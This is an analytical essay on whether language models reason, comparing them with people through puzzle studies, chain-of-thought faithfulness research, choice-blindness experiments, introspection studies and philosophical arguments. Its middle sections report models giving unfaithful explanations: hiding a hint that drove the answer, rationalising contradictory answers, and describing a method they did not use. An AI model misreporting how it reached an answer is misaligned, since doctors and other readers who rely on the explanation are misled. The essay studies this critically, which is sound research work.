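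Letting models run code changes the results considerably. When Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini solvable River Crossing puzzles without tools, it sometimes labeled them "logically impossible". With code, it solved a version with 20 pairs. Its first plan failed in a simulation it ran, so it switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, had the same tools but never detected that its plan was wrong. This evidence comes from only a few recorded sessions.

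Apple's researchers deliberately excluded tools. They compare a model that uses code to a student in a maths exam who wants to use software to integrate. The comparison works for Tower of Hanoi, because a model can recall the standard program without thinking about the puzzle. It works less well for o4-mini's session, where the code showed that the plan was wrong but the model still had to find a better one.

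### How people do on the same puzzle

In *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022) gave the puzzle to 129 students and then to 371 young adults online, none of whom reported experience with it. Some participants saw the discs move on a screen. Others had only a still picture of the puzzle and had to imagine the moves, and the students among them were not allowed to write on the picture. Everyone had 15 minutes per puzzle. The table shows the percentage who finished.

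| Participants and puzzle | On screen | In the head |
|---|---|---|
| Students, four discs | 100 | 91 |
| Students, five discs | 93 | 63 |
| Online, four discs | 96 | 88 |
| Online, five discs | 87 | 55 |

These people took a much easier test than Apple's models. The program told them when they broke a rule and let them carry on. Participants working in their heads could also ask to see the current position, and on the five-disc puzzle, those online did so an average of 13 to 16 times. Extra moves didn't count against anyone, and online participants who solved the four-disc puzzle used about twice the minimum number.

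People do worse when they are scored on how few moves they use. Eielts, Pouw and colleagues (2018), in *Co-thought gesturing supports more complex problem solving*, gave 73 students two and a half minutes to plan before they touched the discs. With three discs, 82% got the best possible score, but only 38% did with four.

Neither study went beyond five discs. At the pace people kept with five discs in the online experiment, the 255 moves needed for eight discs would take about 22 minutes on screen and an hour in their heads. Marcus grants that many people fail with eight discs, and Chan admits to being almost certainly unable to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. Both claims are believable, but neither writer cites a measurement. To apply the parity argument properly, researchers would need to ask people to list all 255 moves, with pen and paper if the models may write too, and fail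 anyone who makes one illegal move.

The human results support part of Marcus's claim that people fail for lack of memory, since being able to see the discs raised the completion rate for five discs by about 30 percentage points. It is harder to deny models the same excuse, because a model has to work out the current position from the text so far rather than look it up in a table stored in its gigabytes of memory. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which models use information less reliably as the text gets longer. Marcus still has a point, because a model can write down the position after each move, which would give it much of the help that people got from seeing the discs.

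### Reliable computation as a standard

Marcus's main reply to the comparison with people is that machines should compute reliably even where people don't. He would not trust global infrastructure to a system that makes arithmetic mistakes, even though people make them too. He also warns that users who see a model succeed with four discs can wrongly conclude that it has a general solution. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, quotes a later post in which Marcus asks why anyone considers such models "the royal road to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's).

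These are good reasons to demand reliability from a machine before relying on it, but they don't make reliability a test of reasoning. A mathematician can reason and still lose her place at move 180, while a ten-line program can solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without reasoning.

An engineer who wants to know whether a system will do a job should test the whole system, including any code it can run. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model reasons has to find out why it fails. For that, a mistake in a puzzle with two actors and two agents can be more informative than a mistake at move 180 of a long puzzle.

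Engineers can also make a model more reliable without changing the model. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* describes a model working through MD5, a standard procedure that turns any data into a short code, in a 196-step record. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a single error can spoil the result. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable with self-consistency, which means running the same calculation several times and taking the most common answer. A model that fails a long task without this checking may pass with it, even though its ability to reason about any single step hasn't changed.

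## Must a reasoner be able to report how it reached its answer?

The tests described so far use a model's answers as evidence of how it reached them. Reasoning models also write out their steps, so critics can ask whether those steps led to the answer. These critics hold that a model was not reasoning if its written steps did not produce its answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer.

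Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four conditions:

- Relevance. Each step makes a difference. If the answer stays the same when someone replaces a step with its opposite, that step did no work.
- Dependence. The answer comes from the steps and not from something else, such as a hint in the question.
- Completeness. The steps mention every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every calculation inside the model.
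- Soundness. The steps follow the standards of good reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this condition less strictly, because a model can reason badly and describe it accurately.

Models often leave out something critical when they explain their reasoning. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. Models usually gave that answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers caution that tests with hints can exaggerate how unfaithful models' explanations are.

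However, a model can work out an answer and still explain its method inaccurately. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined ordinary calculation with a shortcut, roughly "add something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying, which it had not used. The critics' criterion must therefore also assume that whatever produced the answer in place of the written steps was not reasoning.

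### Answering "no" to both questions

Hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning about ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then reversed the comparison in a separate conversation. If X is larger than Y, a model should answer "yes" to "Is X larger than Y?" and "no" to "Is Y larger than X?"

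In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 tries at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

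The researchers used 4,834 pairs and collected ten answers to each question. To avoid counting occasional slips, they called a pair unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, the model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no".
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

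| Model | Reasoning model? | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 1.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | No | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | Yes | 0.04 |

Reasoning models did best, and the last figure in the table represents only two pairs. But a low rate doesn't show that a model's chains of thought are faithful in general. A model that remembered every answer and invented a justification for each would have no unfaithful pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore call this kind of consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

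The researchers also can't be sure that a model leaned toward an answer before it came up with the argument. Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, and its chain of thought could then accurately record reasoning from a false memory. Two findings suggest this isn't the full explanation. Models sometimes kept the same facts and changed only the argument, as Gemini did with the river. The researchers could also partly detect the leaning in a model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

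If a leaning towards "no", rather than the facts about hemispheres, settled Gemini's answer about the salt flat, it is fair to say that Gemini did not reason its way to that answer. The evidence for this is the contradiction between its two answers, not the unfaithfulness of its explanation. Claude also gave an inaccurate account of its addition, even though it had worked out the sum. An unfaithful explanation therefore doesn't show whether a model reasoned its way to its answer.

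### What people can report about their own choices

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position had played a part, nearly everyone denied it.

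Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their view, people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, much as an observer would. In one of their experiments that supports this view, students read an extract from a novel and thought that a particular passage had increased its emotional impact, although the passage had made no detectable difference. Other students, who read the extract without the passage, predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group reported.

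In a 1978 reply, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used the wrong statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and made a claim that no evidence could refute, according to a summary on PhilArchive. The third objection is reasonable, because Nisbett and Wilson attributed even correct reports to a lucky choice of theory.

Another objection is that an effect on a group doesn't show what any one member could have known. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. So about half of the students who gave a target word would probably have given it anyway. A student who explained, "My mother uses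 Tide", may have been right, and the experiment can't identify the students who were wrong. Smith and Miller also reanalysed a related study and found clear evidence that its participants did have access to their mental processes.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had largely chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports. We still can't infer from their results how often people are wrong about their reasons in everyday life.

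*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment misunderstand what introspection is about. A shopper might correctly report that one pair seemed softer without knowing that its position had made it seem so. The report would be accurate but incomplete, like a chain of thought that leaves out a hint.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons for their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed pairs of photographs of women's faces to 120 people and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead.

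People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers included suspicions reported later. The team calls this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". Most of the others explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so their explanation can't have been the reason for the original choice. These cases avoid the problem with group effects.

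Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones and found very few differences in wording. A fluent, confident explanation is therefore poor evidence of its own accuracy, whether a person or a model gives it. The explanations of real choices may still have been true, since a true account and an invented one can use similar words.

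The participants in these experiments explained their choices afterwards, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer and may use it to reach that answer. Thinking aloud is a closer human equivalent to a chain of thought, though the Plymouth students' remarks suggest that it can include rationalisation too.

### Testing people and models in similar ways

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested both people and models for choice blindness. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot responses and explained some of their choices. On four trials each, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the swapped response, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and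 accurate".

Wu also had 15 models choose between responses and then told each model that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. In another version, where the models first gave only their choice without reasons, four were significantly easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost always detected the false claim in both versions.

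Most models did far better than the people, but their task was easier because their original choice and both responses were still in the conversation, whereas the people had to rely on memory. Rereading an earlier choice is sensible, but a model that does so isn't observing its own thinking.

A better test of introspection is whether someone can report how much weight they give to different considerations. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made by 100 fictional characters. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between flats. The researchers had given each character random preferences about five features, such as ceiling height, but the training examples showed only the choices. They then did three things:

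1. They had the models make new choices for each character and calculated the weights that best explained them.
2. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature.
3. They compared the reported weights with the calculated ones.

The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Without the training, the models' reports were almost unrelated to these weights, so general knowledge about what people like can't explain the result. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for characters that those examples did not cover.

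Plunkett and colleagues tested no people, but others have run similar experiments on them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86, across several studies, between the importance people said they gave each factor and its actual weight in their choices. These were higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, the average correlation for parents choosing between schools was lower, at 0.39.

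The researchers calculated these numbers differently, so we can't use them as a ranking. The range from 0.57 to 0.86 comes from comparing each person's reported weights with that person's actual weights, while the 0.39 comes from comparing parents with one another on one factor at a time. The figures for models combine all 100 characters. The models also reported preferences that researchers had just trained into them, while the people reported their own. The studies do show that both people and models can report some of what drives their choices, and that both make substantial errors.

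It is less clear how the models do this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but points out that training may have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they would then be recalling instead of observing a decision. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people's correct reports came from general beliefs about causes.

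Researchers can investigate this in models by examining their internal components. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) compared the components models relied on when deciding with those they relied on when reporting. They found that the two were more similar in models that reported accurately than in models that didn't. This let them tell the two kinds of models apart without checking what the reports said, at least in the restricted setting they studied.

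*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different method, in which researchers insert the representation of a concept into a model's activations and ask the model about its internal state. The paper concludes that models have a limited form of introspective awareness. According to Wu, even the best models detected the inserted concept only 20% of the time.

### Right answers from unintended rules

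A related charge is that models give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

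The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule. They sorted the rules into three groups: those that captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often and output the one with the second smallest code number. This fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer.

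For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from an earlier study of people. The table shows results for models that received the grids as text and could run code.

| Who answered | Correct grids (%) | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 |
| People | 73.0 | about 7 |

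The human figure is uncertain because the earlier study collected rules only for puzzles that people solved, and about 19% of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If the unclassified rules were like the rest, the human figure would be about 9% (7 out of 81). If all of them were unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, nearly the same as for o3. That assumption is extreme, so people probably did use the intended rules more often than o3, but the size of the difference is unclear.

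Models sometimes stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29%. People may have made the same mistake, but we can't tell how often, because their rules are missing for the puzzles they didn't solve. For the same reason, we can't tell how often an unintended rule led people to a wrong answer. The data therefore let us compare the rules that people and models gave for correct answers, but not how well they understood the puzzles overall.

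People also saw colours, while the models in the table were given a number for each colour. Because numbers have an order that colours lack, someone looking at a picture would be much less likely to think of a rule about the "second smallest" value. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given numbers might use similar shortcuts, and that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are challenging the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction. Their results do weaken that inference, but reasoning can still produce an unintended rule that fits all the examples.

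This evidence also depends on models reporting their rules accurately. A critic who dismisses a model's explanations as unfaithful can't accept them without question when they reveal a bad rule. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the stated rule and found that it did in more than 90% of the cases they examined. The rules are therefore reasonable evidence, although a model could have found the grid some other way and then described a rule that fits it.

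Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues avoid this difficulty in a larger study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (November 2026), by testing whether a model can apply a rule repeatedly. They created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to eight reasoning models whose weights are public. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

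A shortcut that works on only some grids would produce this pattern, but so would applying the right rule carelessly. Someone who knew the rule and got each grid right 95% of the time would complete all ten in only about 60% of puzzles (0.95¹⁰). If Qwen3.5-27B had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would complete all ten in only about 1% of puzzles. It actually did so in 23%, which suggests that it had a dependable method for only some puzzles. The study reports no human scores on the new puzzles, so we don't know how consistently people would solve them.

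Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations even when their rules and layouts differed. The representations grouped more strongly by operation than by the designers' concepts, so the models seem to form abstractions, though not always the ones the designers had in mind. The researchers have not yet shown that the models use these representations to solve the puzzles.

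### Relying on a model's explanation

The parity argument works well against the requirement that a reasoner truthfully report how it reached its answer, because people also give false accounts of how they reached their decisions. A critic may still argue that the process that produced the answer was of the wrong kind, but needs evidence about that process.

People also make mistakes when they explain their reasoning, but that doesn't make a model's explanations any more reliable. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and they estimate that 21.7% depend on the chain being an accurate account of what the model did. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. If a model recommends a treatment because of a hint in the patient's notes but cites the test results as its reason, a doctor who relies on the explanation will be misled.

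The way models learn to write these explanations is one reason to be cautious about them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that when a model has learned to produce text alongside a process, people mistake the text for a report on that process. Training that rewards only correct answers does not directly require the text to describe how the model found them.

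How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking a proof needs only the written steps to be valid, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that some models reached correct answers to hard mathematical problems through an illogical step, but identified the step as illogical when asked about it separately. A reader could catch such an error without knowing how the model works internally.

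Reading the chain of thought can't show whether a patient's postcode influenced a recommendation, because a coherent explanation may leave the postcode out. A more direct test is to change only the postcode and see whether the recommendation changes over repeated tries.

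## Is it ever right to ask for more evidence from a model than from a person?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that critics who want evidence about the process behind a model's answers are asking for something we rarely ask of one another. We credit other people with intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues argue that we should treat machines the same way, and conclude that current language models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do.

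Erika Johnson's description of the article for the University of California lists three tiers of evidence. The first covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The article holds that the best models have reached the first two and that few people ever reach the third. It also says that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

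*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that "human-level intelligence" is such a mixture of abilities that the question of whether a model has it has no single answer. But the argument works just as well for reasoning alone, which is a narrower notion. If what people say and do is enough to show that they reason, we should conclude the same about a model that says and does the same things.

### A machine that looks up its replies

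In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described an imaginary machine to show that sensible conversation is not enough to establish intelligence. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed within an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. It produces each later reply the same way, using the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far.

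This machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers worked out every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence of his own ability.

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do. In a comment at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected that a large enough look-up table could do any such task that involves only typing, so the definition can't be right. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, disputes his conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

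Block also estimated how long the list would be. He supposed that 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He didn't think the size mattered, because a definition has to hold in every possible case, including ones that could never occur.

Whether the table could be built matters a great deal when we judge a real machine. Gilestro points out that since nobody could build it, any real system that passes a demanding enough conversation test must be doing something more interesting than the table would. Maudlin answers that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good replies without being larger than the universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

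### Different starting points

Maudlin has a better argument, about what we know before we see any behaviour. He can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant. If he knew that many people had spent years making convincing fake fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, he argues, it matters whether an answer came from a person with a normal brain and no phone to consult, or from a program that a large team of engineers built to produce such answers. He regards considering the source as using all the available evidence, not as bias.

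A calculation with odds makes the argument clearer. Suppose that a system either reasons or only imitates reasoning, and that we have some initial odds that it reasons. Seeing how it behaves should change those odds as follows:

new odds = initial odds × P(behaviour if it reasons) / P(behaviour if it imitates)

The fraction is how many times as likely a reasoner is as an imitator to show the behaviour. Suppose it is ten, and a person and a model behave identically. The initial odds in the table are only illustrative.

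| | Initial odds that it reasons | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 99 to 1 | 990 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Model | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |

The same behaviour leaves us almost certain that the person reasons but nearly undecided about whether the model does. To become as confident about the model as we were about the person at the start, we would need evidence that multiplies the odds by 891 (99 × 9). Three independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by ten would be enough. Ten similar arithmetic problems might not be, because an imitator that had learned the pattern would solve them all.

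It can be right to ask for more evidence from a model than from a person. Consistency requires us to use the same rule of inference for both, even if it leads to different conclusions. The rule also applies when we compare people. If a student may have had a chatbot open while writing an essay, we would want more than a good essay before crediting the student with the argument.

But under this rule, a critic who starts at odds of 1 to 9 should also be able to explain why the odds aren't even, or a million to one against, and has to raise the odds as good evidence comes in.

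Gilestro describes a case in which people failed to do this. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston, wrote accomplished poems in the classical style, but printers there refused to believe she had written them. In 1772, eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she was the author. White poets did not have to pass such an examination. Even after she passed, Thomas Jefferson suggested that she had merely imitated the forms of poetry. Gilestro stresses that the moral situations are not comparable, but sees the same pattern of argument in the claim that models only mimic.

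The printers' doubts came from a racist doctrine, whereas Maudlin's come from facts about how engineers build models. That difference is important, but a critic who starts with reasonable doubts can still repeat Jefferson's mistake of treating every success as more imitation.

### How training on human text changes the evidence

The factor of ten depends on what the system has already seen. Suppose a reasoner would solve a certain problem 80% of the time, and an imitator that had never seen anything like it would solve it 8% of the time. Solving it would then multiply the odds that the system reasons by ten. If the imitator's training text contained similar problems with worked solutions, it might succeed 40% of the time, and the factor would fall to two. The odds that the model reasons would then rise only from 1:9 to 2:9, or an 18% chance.

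Gilestro complains that critics count learning from text against models, although nobody discounts a human expert's knowledge because it came from books. He is right about knowledge, but we do discount an exam result if the candidate saw the questions beforehand. The result is then weaker evidence that the candidate can reason, though it doesn't show that they can't.

New results can raise the factor well above ten, because an imitator has no solution to reproduce if nobody has ever solved the problem. Suppose that a reasoner would prove a certain unproved conjecture once in 100 attempts and an imitator once in 100,000. A proof would then have a factor of 1,000 and would raise the odds that it came from a reasoner from 1:9 to 1,000:9, which is a probability of 99%.

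Some of the first proofs to attract attention were weaker evidence than this. A comment on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quotes a paper about AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, earlier AI-assisted solutions to four of these problems turned out to repeat results already in the literature, and the right expert could easily have solved the problems that the paper itself reports on. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly attribute such proofs to quickly searching and recombining existing techniques.

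They add that some of Erdős's problems remained unsolved because they were obscure rather than deep. A proof of a conjecture that many experts have tried and failed to prove is much harder to dismiss, because obscurity can't explain why the conjecture was open, and no training text could contain a proof that nobody had found.

Human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, and choosing which ones to combine is a large part of mathematical reasoning, so a critic couldn't dismiss such a proof just because the system had only recombined known techniques. Blind trial and error couldn't explain the result either, even with a program to reject the failures, because the number of possible proofs grows so quickly with length that, as with Block's list, there would be far too many to try. Such a proof would be strong evidence about the system that found it, but much weaker evidence about a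 small chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash.

### Does the known mechanism already explain the behaviour?

In another reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and models altogether, calling the symmetry between them "fictitious". He says we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do. We can explain what models do, he says, because engineers designed them and we know that they work by statistically optimising the prediction of tokens. To attribute intelligence to a model, he argues, we would need evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. In a longer statement in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he grants that it is often hard to trace how a model produced a particular answer, but argues that this complexity doesn't make the system mysterious.

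However, we can know what training rewards without knowing what procedure the model learned. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from research on small networks trained to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. A network can memorise the answers to its training problems and later develop a general algorithm that also works on new ones. For a time it contains both, and the memorised answers interfere with the algorithm until further training removes them. The training objective stays the same throughout, so researchers couldn't use it to determine whether the network was recalling an answer or calculating it. They found out by examining the network itself.

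Nobody has done this for most of what large models can do. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the original article, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Token prediction is also only part of the training objective for reasoning models, which are later rewarded for correct answers.

Another problem with Vannacci's demand is that a system we fully understood could never meet it. If neuroscientists one day identified the neural mechanism behind everything people say, we would conclude that we had learned how human intelligence works, not that people had never been intelligent. Likewise, the details of a model's mechanism could show either that it reasons or that it relies on a shortcut.

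The remaining part of Vannacci's argument is close to Maudlin's. Training on human text can produce fluent imitation, which is a reason to start with lower odds that a model is reasoning than that a person is.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) thinks we shouldn't weigh the evidence this way at all. He accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question by defining intelligence in terms of the tasks a system can do. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he hasn't found pyrite. Likewise, a definition that a good simulation would satisfy can't show that a model is more than a simulation. This is a fair criticism of the definition, and Block's machine supports it. But it doesn't affect the calculation with odds, which treats behaviour as evidence of reasoning rather than as reasoning itself.

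Feser also argues that we already know the answer. Computer programs respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so in his view they can only simulate intelligence. He compares them to stage magicians, whose methods can't produce real magic no matter how good the show is. On this view, improving a model only makes the simulation more convincing.

Feser in effect starts with odds of zero, which no evidence can raise. His conclusion therefore depends entirely on his premise about symbols, which he defends in his book *Immortal Souls*. Gilestro objects that the same reasoning would count against brains, because no single neuron or brain region understands language either. The comparison with magicians is also weaker than it looks, because a magician knows how the trick works, whereas nobody can yet explain step by step how a large model reaches most of its answers. Feser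 mentions that models often reveal their lack of understanding through mistakes, but these can't add much to his case if he would reach the same conclusion about a model that made none.

### When does a difference in process matter?

Even if we knew exactly how a model reached its answers, we would still have to decide whether that process counts as reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", which means deciding this by how closely the process resembles ours, even when the model performs as well as people or better. They see it in linguists who deny that models have grammatical competence because models learn statistically. Models' judgements about which sentences are grammatical often agree closely with people's, and there is growing evidence that models represent the hierarchical structure of sentences internally.

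Block had warned against a similar mistake. He imagined that we meet Martians, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals before discovering that their minds work very differently from ours. Denying their intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". His look-up table example shows that at least one kind of process doesn't count as intelligence, but not that only human processes do.

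Millière and Rathkopf think human thought should guide the search for abilities in models, but shouldn't be a standard that models must meet. One could object that it is the natural standard, because it is the only undisputed example of thought we have and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to start from human thought.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues emphasise the opposite danger of assuming that the same answers come from the same process. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi describes one of his experiments, in which fifty people and six language models rated the credibility of news sources and explained their ratings. The models often reached similar conclusions to the people, but the people referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' explanations reflected patterns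 in language. He concludes that models can match human judgements for reasons quite unlike human ones.

The explanations are weak evidence for this, since neither people nor models reliably report how they reached an answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a difference in confidence, which is more informative. When the evidence about a source was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident ratings even when they were told that the evidence was uncertain. This matters to anyone relying on the ratings, but it doesn't show that the models weren't reasoning, because people can reason and still be overconfident.

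Generalisation to new cases is a better test of whether a difference in process matters. Consider three systems that all correctly answer 36 + 59:

- The first adds the digits and carries, as children learn to do at school.
- The second combines an estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit, somewhat as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.
- The third has memorised every sum of two numbers below 100.

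If we ask for 4,736 + 2,859, the third system has no memorized answer to recall. The first can use the same method as before. The second can too, but only if its estimates stay accurate enough for larger numbers. Its unusual method is no reason to deny that it can add unless those estimates become too inaccurate, in which case it will give wrong answers.

A useful test needs new cases in which the suspected shortcut and the general method give different answers. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did the same with photographs they had never seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, deny that this shows abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond what the pigeons had learned to do. New photographs can't distinguish a pigeon that has a concept of a person from one that responds to certain shapes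 and colours, if both would sort them the same way.

Even then, a wrong answer may have another cause. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter reports on Leiter Reports that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges' written opinions leave out some of their real reasons, such as political preferences, so models can't learn them from the text. One commenter replied that this sounds like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, because a student who applies the written law to a new case is reasoning, even if a judge would decide it differently.

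Block describes another machine that would pass any test of generalisation. It calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. It would answer new questions exactly as you would, but Block thinks it would not be intelligent, because it would only be computing the paths of particles. If he is right, a difference in process can matter even when no behaviour could reveal it. Someone who equates reasoning with reliable success would disagree. Someone who cares about process might disagree too, because the simulated brain would go through the same steps as yours.

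## How can a test hold people and models to one standard?

Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but this may reflect poor control of their hands rather than a failure to understand gravity. When psychologists showed them puppet shows instead, babies looked longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if the floating ones surprised them. Judging babies by how they handled toys had made them seem more different from adults than they are.

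In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) uses this example to argue that researchers should compare people with machines as carefully as psychologists compare adults with infants or chimpanzees. He proposes three principles and illustrates each with neural networks that recognise images.

- Limit machines like people. A change to a photograph that is too small for people to see can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. Researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that still fooled them. Those changes made the cat look more like a dog to people too, and people who saw the picture only briefly called it a dog.
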